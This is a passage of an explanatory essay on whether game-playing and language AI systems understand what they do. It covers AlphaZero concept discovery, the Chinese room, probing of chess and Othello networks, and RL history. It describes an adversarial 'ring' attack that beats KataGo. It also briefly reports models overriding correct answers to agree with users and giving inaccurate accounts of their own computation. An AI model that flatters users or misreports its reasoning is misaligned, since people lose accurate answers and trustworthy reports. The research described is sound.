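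That answer explains why the researchers deserve praise, but it doesn't show that the program lacks intelligence. Imagine two players who find the same moves in every position, one who grew up in the ordinary way and one designed by engineers. Both would be equally useful to someone who wanted a strong move. Whether the engineered player understands its moves is a further question, which depends on how it works rather than who built it.

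The teacher comparison also suggests a test. If the knowledge belonged to the teachers, they should be able to state it, and other experts shouldn't need to learn it from the pupil.

### Grandmasters as pupils

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero that were new to human players. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had already found many human chess concepts in its network, which was trained without human games.

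When the network processes a position, each unit produces a number. Schut and colleagues compared these numbers along the line of play AlphaZero preferred with the numbers along lines it had rejected. They then searched for a set of weights v, as many of them zero as possible, such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Here z⁺ is the list of numbers from the preferred line, z⁻ is the list from a rejected one, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Such a v picks out something that there is more of in the line AlphaZero chose. They treated each v as a possible concept.

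To find the candidate concepts worth teaching, the researchers took a copy of AlphaZero from partway through its training that seldom chose the same moves as the finished program. They trained this copy on examples of each concept and checked whether it did better on new examples. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then removed 27.1% of the rest because those concepts fitted human games too well.

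Four grandmasters, all of whom held or had held world championship titles, worked through puzzles based on the remaining concepts without being told what the concepts were. They first tried one set on their own, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to it, and finally tried a new set.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
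| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The purpose of the extra move becomes clear several moves later, when White gives up the queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a bishop and a knight, worth six together. White stands better after the sacrifice because the pawn's advance has weakened Black's king, and would have been losing if the pawn had not moved. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

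Four grandmasters are a very small sample, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the later puzzles may have been easier, and the grandmasters may have just learned to look for strange moves. A comparison group that practised on other puzzles would have helped to rule out these explanations, but the study had none. An answer counted as correct if it matched what AlphaZero played. The study is therefore only modest evidence that people can learn these ideas.

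It is better evidence about where the ideas came from. World-class players missed three-quarters of the solutions at first, and one called a key idea in another puzzle "not natural". The researchers, one of whom had helped build AlphaZero, needed a new mathematical method to find the concepts and still had trouble describing them in words. It is debatable whether these concepts are as general as the concept of the opposition in checkers, McCarthy's standard for a learning program. But nobody at DeepMind had put them into the program, except in the sense that someone who writes a program to compute π puts in its thousandth digit.

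### Two proofs from 2026

The systems that now prove theorems have received far more human input than AlphaZero did. AlphaZero could learn from a game's rules and unlimited practice, which mathematics doesn't provide.

3-SAT is a version of the satisfiability problems on which researchers compared old and new solvers. Each condition involves three true-or-false statements, and with n statements there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. Better methods had reduced the work, but in the worst case each extra statement still multiplied it by some fixed amount. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many other results in computer science depended on, no method could avoid this growth. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), Anthropic published a method that avoids it. An internal version of Claude, the company's language model, had found the core of the algorithm on 16 October without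 human input.

A defender of the programmer argument can point out that Claude, unlike AlphaZero, learned from an enormous amount of human writing and had decades of research on problems like 3-SAT to draw on. OpenAI's system refuted the same hypothesis at about the same time, which suggests that the published work had brought the answer within reach. Claude does owe a debt, but mostly to the people who did that research. Few of them had anything to do with programming Claude, and they hadn't found the algorithm themselves. A human mathematician who found it after reading the same papers would cite them and get the credit for the discovery.

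Once researchers had the idea, they could follow it and improve on it. Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that they posted simpler proofs within days.

Credit for proving the Riemann hypothesis is more mixed. The conjecture, made in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. It was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics until 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. Alpöge had guided the approach, but in an account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), he says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

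The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading it at one line a second, without stopping, would take more than six months. The Lean community certified the proof the next day, and a version of 76,000 lines followed on 25 November. For a few days, mathematicians could be confident that the hypothesis was true before anyone could have read the whole argument. Wiener had warned in 1960 that people might understand a machine's work only long after the machine had finished it. The delay was harmless here because, unlike his bottle factory, a proof does nothing before people read it.

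Nobody can tell from the finished proof how much Alpöge contributed. Finding out would take something like the chess experiments that swapped old and new programs between machines. The same model would have to try the problem without Alpöge, and Alpöge would have to try it with a weaker model. The 3-SAT result shows that a model can sometimes find the central idea alone, but that was a different problem. Any credit Alpöge deserves is for mathematics and doesn't depend on who wrote Claude's code.

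## Do these machines understand what they are doing?

A sceptic can still object that a program doesn't understand its moves, whoever deserves the credit for them. "Understand" can mean at least three things, and each requires different evidence.

| To understand a subject is to... | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|
| perform well across varied cases, including strange ones | Tests on cases that the makers didn't prepare for |
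| have an internal model of it, meaning something inside that matches the subject and guides behaviour | Finding the model, changing it and seeing whether the behaviour changes to match |
| be conscious of what the words, pieces or signals mean | Nobody has an agreed test |

People who disagree about whether a machine understands often mean different things by the word. In *The Brains Behind Watson*, Boris Katz took blunders such as "Toronto" to show that Watson was incapable of anything like human cognition. Fewer blunders would partly answer that complaint, which is about performance. Parnas complained that Eliza lacked an internal model. Arcane Knowledge, a personal website, objected in 2011 that Watson could work out which sense of "bat" a clue used without knowing what a bat was. Better scores wouldn't have answered that objection, because it was about awareness.

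### The Chinese room

The best-known argument that programs understand nothing comes from Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. His main example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets a burnt one and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether he ate it, such a program would answer no, although the story doesn't say, because Schank's group had supplied information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers held that the program literally understood the story. Searle's reply was a thought experiment:

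1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. The rules identify the characters only by their shapes.
2. People outside pass in more Chinese writing. They call the batches a script, a story and questions, but Searle doesn't know that.
3. He follows the rules and passes characters back. To the people outside, these are answers as good as a native speaker's.
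4. He has done everything that a computer running the program would do, and he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese.
5. Running the program is therefore not enough for understanding, and a computer that runs it doesn't understand Chinese either.

Searle believed that machines can think, since he considered brains to be machines, and he accepted that an artificial device with the same causal powers as a brain could think too. He denied only that running a program is enough to produce understanding.

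In 2011 Searle applied the Chinese room argument to Watson in a *Wall Street Journal* article, which Warthen's *Just FYI* quotes at length. He argued that Watson, like the man in the room, had no way to get from symbols to what they stand for. "Symbols are not meanings", he wrote. Neither the details of Watson's search and scoring nor its mistakes mattered to him. He had assumed that the room's answers were perfect, so his argument would have applied equally to a Watson that never missed a clue.

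According to the systems reply, the man is part of a system that includes the rule book and his notes, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for a hamburger. Searle also thought the reply implied that minds are everywhere, since one can describe a stomach as processing information.

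Several philosophers think memorising the rules doesn't settle the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a response from David Cole, who imagined asking the room in Chinese how tall it is or what it had for breakfast. The answers wouldn't reflect Searle's memories or opinions. If running the program did create someone who understood Chinese, that person wouldn't be Searle, even if both occupied the same head. So the fact that Searle doesn't understand Chinese doesn't show that nobody there does, and step 5 doesn't follow from step 4 without an extra assumption. Searle could fairly reply that nobody has shown that a second mind exists, but he was trying to prove that there isn't one.

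The scale of the example also makes intuition a poor guide. The language model GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and does roughly 350 billion additions and multiplications for each word. A man doing one operation a second would need about 11,000 years per word. Paul and Patricia Churchland made a similar point by imagining someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and decides that light can't be electromagnetic. The magnet does make electromagnetic waves, but it moves far too slowly to make visible ones.

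Supporters of the robot reply concede that a computer shut in a room can't know what "hamburger" means. They propose giving it cameras, wheels and arms, so that its symbols have some connection with hamburgers. Searle answered that the camera's signals would reach the man in the room as more meaningless symbols, and that he could move the robot's legs without knowing it had any. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that a man passing symbols along may be the wrong kind of connection, and that its failure wouldn't show that every kind would fail. A Waymo car already has cameras and wheels, and Searle's answer would apply to it whether or not it obeyed the cones marking a road closure.

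The argument is therefore about consciousness, or something close to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in 2010 Searle summarised its conclusion in terms of consciousness and intentionality (the property of being about something), a change that the 1980 argument doesn't directly support. Someone who thinks understanding doesn't require consciousness can agree that the man experiences only squiggles and still ask what is in the rule book.

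### Why the parts always look blind

After Deep Blue beat Kasparov, many commentators objected that the machine couldn't understand chess because it searched blindly through millions of moves. Drew McDermott replied in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* that any real explanation of intelligence has to break it into smaller steps that are not intelligent, because a step that needed intelligence would still need explaining. A neuron on its own shows no intelligence either, so a complete account of Kasparov's brain would look as blind as Deep Blue's program.

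McDermott supposed that grandmasters' skill came mostly from comparing the board with 10,000 positions they had studied earlier. We would call this insight, because the right position "just occurs to them". A computer could do the same thing by checking the positions one at a time, and anyone watching would call that mechanical. McDermott thought grandmasters couldn't tell by introspection which description fits them, since people are unaware of almost everything that goes on in their minds.

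This refutes the commentators' objection, which would rule out every possible mind. But it doesn't show that Deep Blue understood anything, because a thermostat has blind parts too. McDermott agreed that Deep Blue was "not actually intelligent", but because it was too narrow. It couldn't recognise a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* (1997) that Deep Blue had to use chess knowledge to decide which lines to ignore, because no machine could search them all. He was willing to call that thinking. He and McDermott agreed about what the machine could do but disagreed about whether intelligence requires breadth. Deep Blue also met the standard of having an internal model, since it had an exact record of the board and thousands of evaluation terms, but people had written that model. Nobody writes such a model into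 a neural network, so researchers have to look for one.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

In 2016 an article in The Conversation argued that computers did not see the chessboard as strong players do. Experts see groups of pieces, threats and blockades. After looking at a position from a real game for five seconds, they can rebuild it much better than novices can, but they lose that advantage when the pieces are placed at random. The article concluded that this higher level of perception "still eludes AI". The following year AlphaZero learned chess from self-play, and researchers could test the claim by looking for such concepts in its network.

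The researchers used a probe, a small formula for reading one fact from the numbers inside a network. Suppose a layer has three units, and we want to know whether their outputs encode that a player can capture the enemy queen. We run the network on thousands of positions, record the three outputs each time, and fit weights that give a positive total when the queen is capturable and a negative one when it isn't. If the weights are 2, −1 and 0, with 0.5 to subtract at the end, outputs of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7 give 1.8 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.1. This is positive, so the probe classifies the queen as capturable. We then check whether the probe is also right about positions that weren't used to fit it.

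The network can't add information about a position, because everything already follows from where the pieces are, but it can make that information easier to use. A photograph with its pixels scrambled contains as much information as the original, yet nobody can see the picture. A probe is deliberately simple, so it should succeed only where the network has already done most of the processing needed to make the information usable.

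Thomas McGrath and his colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, used 100,000 positions from human games to fit probes for *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*. They fitted probes for many concepts, at every layer and at many stages of AlphaZero's training. For comparison, they fitted the same kind of probe to the raw board and to random numbers. The probes detected many human concepts, such as whether the opponent threatens checkmate, far better after AlphaZero's training than before. They also predicted the total score that the conventional program Stockfish 8 would give a position, explaining more than 75% of the variation in it. Some concepts, many of them about pawns, never became detectable.

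In 12 extreme errors, the probe rated White's position much higher than Stockfish's formula did. White could take Black's queen in all 12. Stockfish's formula can leave out such a capture because Stockfish's search will examine it, but the output of AlphaZero's network apparently reflected it already.

These results count against the claim in The Conversation, at least for the concepts that the probes found. They show less about whether AlphaZero used those concepts. McGrath and colleagues stressed that a probe measures correlation and may detect something that merely accompanies the concept. To show that a network uses a model, researchers have to interfere with that model.

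### Looking ahead without a search

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, did interfere. They studied the network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that works much like AlphaZero, with the program's search switched off. Without search, the network processes each position only once, but it still reaches a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker version didn't.

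In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. A network that only recognised familiar patterns would have no obvious reason to store anything important at h4. To test whether it did, the researchers ran the network on each puzzle and on a slightly altered position, then copied the numbers for a single square from the altered run into the original one. In a middle layer, doing this at the destination of the player's second move lowered the odds of the right first move by an amount equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the destination of the first move, produced a drop equivalent to a fall from 50% to only about 37%.

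A probe could also predict where that later move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in an untrained copy of the network. So in difficult positions the network represented a future move and used it to choose the present one. Jenner and colleagues had chosen positions that call for looking ahead, and they didn't test whether the network compares different lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that the same network considers several lines and looks up to seven moves ahead, though this varied a lot between positions.

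Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) made an important correction in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* by working out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer chose the right move but the final layer chose a different one. Almost half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. The look-ahead was working normally, but later layers increasingly favoured safe moves, which is sensible in most games but a mistake when the winning move is a sacrifice. When the researchers altered the network's internal numbers to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles in which it had previously abandoned the right move.

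A network can therefore have an accurate model of a position and still play badly, because something else in the network outweighs the model. Researchers can't conclude from a bad move that the network has no model, or from an accurate model that the network will play well.

### A board that nobody showed it

A chess network receives the board as input, so it would be more surprising to find that a network had a model of something it had never received. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, tested for such a model using Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal can depend on discs all over the board.

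A small transformer learned to predict the next move in a game by training on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares such as C4. Nobody gave it the rules or a picture of the board, or told it that C4 is next to C5. Researchers then used probes to try to read from the network whether each square was black, white or empty.

| | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
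| Top prediction is an illegal move | 93.29% | 0.01% |
| Errors by a probe with one layer of weights | 28.7% | 22.2% |
| Errors by a probe with two layers | 26.2% | 1.7% |

The probe figures come from the network's seventh layer. Memorisation doesn't explain the legal moves. Li and colleagues trained another copy without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%.

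*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) retells the finding as a story about someone who plays Othello within earshot of an unseen listener. The listener starts calling out moves, nearly all of them legal, and the player discovers two kinds of seed laid out in a grid that matches the game. The player can then swap a seed and see whether the next call fits the altered grid. Li and colleagues did the equivalent by changing the network's internal numbers until the probe read one disc as the other colour. The network's predictions shifted towards moves legal on the altered board.

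The poor result for the simpler probe depended on how the researchers had labelled the discs. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg instead labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and one layer of weights was then enough. The network had a simple record of the board, but from the mover's point of view. A disc is black if it belongs to the mover and Black is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and White is to move. Working out a disc's colour from that record is in effect the exactly-one-input task again, which a single layer of weights can't do.

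Later research has mostly confirmed that the network represents the board internally. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) recovered the board layout from seven different language models trained on Othello moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating its internal board and then using it to find legal moves. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses the same case to support its view that understanding consists in having a suitable internal model.

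Other evidence suggests that such models are less useful than they look. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave every Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained networks further on a few labelled games. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to two lists of moves that lead to the same position. The networks instead tended to group positions by which moves were legal next, because their original task had required nothing more. Two quite different boards can have the same legal moves.

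The same researchers trained a transformer on simulated planets. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had never encountered. When they trained it further to give the force on each planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed from one set of data to another. Kepler could also predict orbits without knowing the law of gravity, so accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that a network has learned the law. But predicting orbits never required the network to work out forces, and the result doesn't show that a network trained on a wider range of physics would fail in the same way.

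### How amateurs beat superhuman Go programs

KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself, plays far better than any person, yet it has lost to a much weaker program. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and their colleagues trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Their first attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, so that it lost under the scoring rules that computers use. Many Go players found this unconvincing, because amateurs could easily beat the attacker and KataGo would have won under the rules people normally play by.

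The next attack involved no such loophole. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker places a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. A fairly ordinary player can see that the ring is in danger, but KataGo kept estimating that it was almost certain to win until it was too late to save the stones. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and still won most games when KataGo searched for far longer.

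Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, used the method to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo in early 2023 without help from a computer. The method also worked on other leading programs, which suggests that the weakness came from something they had in common rather than a bug in one of them.

KataGo's search applied the capture rule correctly whenever it reached a capture, but its network could not reliably tell whether a group was in danger for groups of every shape. The network had learned to judge the shapes that turn up in self-play, where strong players rarely build large rings. One suggestion was that it passed information about empty points from stone to stone, and so counted the same points more than once around a loop. Because the network rated the ring as safe, the search seldom examined the moves that would have captured it.

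KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues, including Pelrine, tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each.

| Defence | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from the attack | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of attack and retraining | 81% |
| Replacing the convolutional network with a transformer | 78% |

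Some of the defences stopped the old attack, but most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring. The transformer's failure also makes it unlikely that convolution was the only cause. Human players have blind spots too, and Kasparov once resigned a drawn game against Deep Blue. But a person who has lost one ring usually knows to watch for others, whatever their shape. KataGo could play millions more games and still not learn to do this in general. Judged by its performance, it understood Go extremely well in ordinary games but poorly in some that players could easily arrange.

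### Inside language models

The Othello networks are tiny, and each does one job. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model, completed the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They found that a pattern of activity representing Texas contributed to the answer "Austin". When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Like the experiment that altered the Othello board, this shows that the network uses an internal model, in this case of two connected facts about geography.

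The researchers also watched the model add 36 and 59. One set of units estimated the rough size of the total while another computed the last digit, 5, and combining the two gave 95. When they asked how it had done this, the model described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. This explanation was wrong because the model had learned to add in one way and to explain addition in another. McDermott would have pointed out, though, that people aren't reliable about their own thinking either.

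Language models can also reach a right answer internally and then output a wrong one, as Leela's network did. Sandmann and colleagues cite research from 2024 and 2026 in which intermediate layers contained the correct answer but later layers replaced it, because the prompt included false examples or the model tended to agree with the user. Such errors are failures of performance and weak evidence that the model lacked the knowledge.

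An experiment that Lindsey reported in October 2025 comes closer to testing for consciousness. The researchers inserted the pattern for a concept into a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. At its best, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, before the concept had appeared in anything it wrote. So some of a model's statements about its internal state depend on that state and are not just imitations of how people talk. This would not have persuaded Searle, because the man in the Chinese room could follow a rule for reporting which page of the book he had open and still not know that he was answering a question.

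## Did work on games, quizzes and driving lead toward more general systems?

The copy of AlphaZero that learned chess can only play chess, however good its model of the board. Building it could still have brought general systems closer if its methods work on other problems. People have argued about such claims since the 1960s.

### The first step and the tree

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had called McCarthy's advice taker half-baked, organised the first international conference on machine translation in 1952. Early translation programs solved many problems quickly, and their developers came to believe that a finished system was close. Bar-Hillel wrote in 1960 that they had solved only the simplest problems, and that the few left were very hard. He called this mistake the fallacy of the first step. When a computer first does something badly, people assume that it will soon do it well. He thought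 getting from "badly" to "well" usually takes much longer than getting from "not at all" to "badly".

In a 1967 talk, Bar-Hillel gave chess as an example, saying that a program that plays its first six or seven moves well may still play the rest of the game badly. The day before, Papert had told the same audience that a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT played like a talented person with two years' experience, so Bar-Hillel admitted that he seemed to be wrong. Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023) recounts that he later went to MIT to play the program. It played by the book until the tenth move, when Bar-Hillel chose a move that experts wouldn't recommend. The program took a minute and a half to reply and blundered. Bar-Hillel was right about that program, but thirty years later Deep Blue could play the whole game well.

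The AI researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, replied that by this definition someone who climbs a tree for the first time has made "tangible progress toward flight to the moon". He thought digital computers had a similar limit. A good chess player notices an undefended rook without checking the pieces one at a time, but Dreyfus believed that digital computers could only work by checking them one at a time. He concluded that strong chess and everyday language would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort".

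Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, objected that Dreyfus never asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better. Dreyfus had also emphasized that a chess program lost to a ten-year-old in 1960, but a newer program beat Dreyfus himself while his paper was in press.

Dreyfus was wrong to think that digital computers couldn't pick strong chess moves without searching through the alternatives. Leela's chess network does this on ordinary chips. The advice at the end of his paper has held up better. He wrote that a man trying to reach space by climbing a tree would have done more for space travel by climbing down and discovering fire and the wheel. If general systems came from work unrelated to games, Dreyfus had a point, even though machines went on to win the games.

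People kept announcing first steps despite Bar-Hillel's warning. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes descriptions of Deep Blue as "the first step of an AI revolution", of Watson as "a first step into cognitive systems" and of GPT-3 as a "step toward general intelligence". The description of GPT-3 is by far the best justified of the three, because later language models used its methods.

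### Fruit flies and racing flies

In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the *Drosophila*, or fruit fly, of artificial intelligence. McCarthy explained the comparison in *Some Drosophilae of Artificial Intelligence* (1989). Elephants are more useful than fruit flies, but a geneticist can keep 1,000 flies in a bottle and breed a new generation in two weeks. Chess is similarly convenient because it has exact rules, a clear result and many strong players to compare a program with.

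McCarthy was disappointed by what people did with chess. In *AI as Sport* (1997), a book review that Science published a month after Deep Blue's win, he compared computer chess to what genetics would be if geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race. There would be some science, he wrote, but "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". He argued that programmers had given up ideas that people need for harder problems, such as discarding unpromising moves and applying what they learned from one failed move to similar positions. They also hadn't worked out how to make a program split a position into parts. McCarthy thought people would play almost as well as usual on a board 8 squares by 32, while the programs of the day couldn't search deeply at all. He wanted tournaments with severe limits on computation, so that better ideas would win.

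He was right that programmers had given up too early on discarding moves, since modern pruning later improved chess programs enormously. He was less right about Go, where he thought that a program would have to split up the board to play well and that nobody knew how to make one do so effectively. AlphaGo won in 2016 without anyone having written a procedure for splitting the board. Learning made the difference, an approach that had started with checkers programs.

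### From checkers to language models

Samuel's program adjusted its score for a position toward the score it got by looking further ahead. The adjustment itself never used the result of the game. Only the fixed value of the pieces kept the program's scores connected to winning. In 1988 Richard Sutton turned the idea into a general method, temporal-difference learning, which works for any task with a sequence of situations and some kind of reward. In its simplest form, the update is

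V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where s is the present situation, s′ is the next one, V is the program's estimate of the reward still to come, and r is any reward it receives on the way. The step size α sets how far the estimate moves, and γ, which is at most 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

In backgammon, let V be the chance of winning, with γ = 1, α = 0.1 and no reward until the game ends. A program gives a position a 60% chance and, a move later, gives the new position 70%. Sutton's rule raises the first estimate to 0.60 + 0.1 × (0.70 − 0.60) = 0.61. If the program then lost because of bad dice rolls, a method that waited for the result would lower the first estimate to 0.60 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.60) = 0.54, although there may have been nothing wrong with the position. Under Sutton's rule, the loss would instead lower the estimates for later positions.

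Gerald Tesauro at IBM used this rule to train a neural network, TD-Gammon, by self-play. The first version, from the early 1990s, received only the board position and learned to play about as well as an earlier program he had trained on expert moves. Tesauro then added hand-made features. After 1.5 million practice games, a later version lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point over 40 games. Experts changed some of their standard openings after studying its play.

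This line of research then stalled. Researchers tried similar training on chess and Go with much weaker results, and some suspected that backgammon happened to suit the method because the dice force a program to try a wide range of positions. In 2012, a critic could fairly have called TD-Gammon another program that played one game well without leading to more general systems.

In 2013 DeepMind combined a close relative of Sutton's rule with a convolutional network and trained it on Atari video games. The network received the screen's pixels and the score. By 2015 the same design, with the same settings, had reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score in 29 of 49 games. It scored nothing in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must do many things correctly before earning any points. The method was fairly general, but the programs it produced were not, since each game needed a freshly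 trained network.

AlphaGo first imitated human games and then improved by self-play, and AlphaZero learned without human games. MuZero, from 2019, didn't have the rules built into its search. It learned to predict the rewards, likely result and good moves that it needed for planning. It matched AlphaZero at the board games and also set records on Atari. DeepMind later adapted it to video compression, where it cut the data needed for a sample of YouTube videos by about 4%.

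| System | What its training aimed at |
|---|---|
| Samuel's checkers program | The score from looking ahead, one turn later |
| TD-Gammon | Mainly its own later estimates, and the result at the end |
| DeepMind's Atari programs | Points just scored, plus the estimate for the next screen |
| AlphaGo and AlphaZero | The final result, and good moves |
| MuZero on Atari | Points over ten steps, plus the estimate after them, and good moves |
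| Language models that practise reasoning | Whether the final answer is right |

To train a language model to reason, researchers give it problems with checkable answers. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and training makes the successful attempts more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average score is 0.25, so each right attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25, before some rescaling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used 200 updates of 512 problems each, with 16 attempts per problem, for a total of about 1.6 million attempts. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this kind of training had raised a model's score on a mathematics competition for American school students from 15.6% to 71%, with no worked solutions to imitate.

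The model improves by trial and error, as Samuel's program did when it played itself. But this version of the training adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, without a temporal-difference step, so it belongs to another branch of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also tried a search like AlphaZero's but gave it up, because text offers far more possible continuations than chess and the company couldn't train a network to score half-finished answers reliably.

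Work on games contributed more clearly to the training that turned text predictors into assistants. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of a program's behaviour and asked which they preferred. They trained a second network to predict the answers and used its predictions as the reward. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, and the method also worked on Atari games. OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT. ChatGPT's training also used a reinforcement learning method that OpenAI had tested on Atari games, and which normally uses temporal differences to estimate how well a program is doing. Samuel's idea therefore became one of many parts of language models' training.

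### What Deep Blue, Watson and driverless cars passed on

Deep Blue contributed very little to later general systems. Its chips could only play chess, most of its evaluation function was specific to chess, and its search method was decades old. Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the work on the checkers program Chinook, thought the biggest contribution of game programs was showing that heavy search could produce excellent results with little knowledge of the subject. According to American Scientist, he cited bioinformatics and optimisation as fields where such methods had also worked. That lesson is useful, but modern general systems rely mainly on a method that Deep Blue's engineers didn't use.

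Watson also contributed little to later systems. Many language models now look up documents before answering, as Watson's DeepQA software did, but question-answering systems did this before Watson, and researchers would probably have developed the modern version without it. IBM still uses the Watson name for AI products, which now run on language models.

Research on driverless cars has mostly borrowed its methods, including convolutional networks, transformers and language models, from elsewhere. But it gave other researchers a good early example of a general problem when ALVINN drifted out of its lane into situations that its recordings of human driving didn't cover. A common remedy is to let the learner act and have an expert correct its mistakes. Researchers now do something similar when they train a small language model on its own answers, with a larger model as the expert.

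### Learning from text

Today's most general systems grew out of work on predicting text, which didn't begin with games. After Shannon's guessing experiments, IBM researchers used statistics about which words follow which to recognise speech, then applied similar ideas to translation. Their translation program, which was given no grammar or dictionary, tabulated which words tended to appear together in matching French and English sentences.

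The transformer also began as a better way to translate, with tests on English, German and French. Work on machine translation, which had made Bar-Hillel distrust first steps, therefore produced the most important design in modern AI. He was right that the methods of the 1950s would not lead to good translation. It took very different methods, but people found them while working on the same narrow task.

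This history supports Dreyfus's argument more strongly for games than for narrow work in general. Programs that learned only from games have not been able to do much else. DeepMind came closest to an exception in 2021, when it trained agents on hundreds of thousands of generated games in a simulated world. The agents could often play new games of the same kind, but they couldn't read a sentence or add two numbers. A language model can do a much wider range of tasks because it learns from text, and people write about nearly everything.

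Training a model only to predict text teaches it to continue whatever people might have written, including their mistakes. With reinforcement learning, it can also learn which of its own attempts work. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof, which combined a language model with the kind of reinforcement learning used in AlphaZero, solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing its proofs in Lean.

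### Training language models on games

A more direct test is to have a general system practise a game and see whether it gets better at something else. Researchers rarely tried this with earlier programs, and a chess network couldn't have taken a test in a subject like mathematics. *LogicPuzzleRL* (2025) points out that researchers usually measured win rates and seldom asked whether the reasoning carried over to such subjects.

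In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by having them play both sides of three simple games: noughts and crosses, a negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. The models wrote out their reasoning before each move and were rewarded only for the result of the game. Training consisted of 400 updates of 128 samples each and included no mathematics problems. The researchers then averaged the models' scores on eight tests, six of them in mathematics. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

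| Model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, pretrained only | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, pretrained only | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B, pretrained only | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to follow instructions | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
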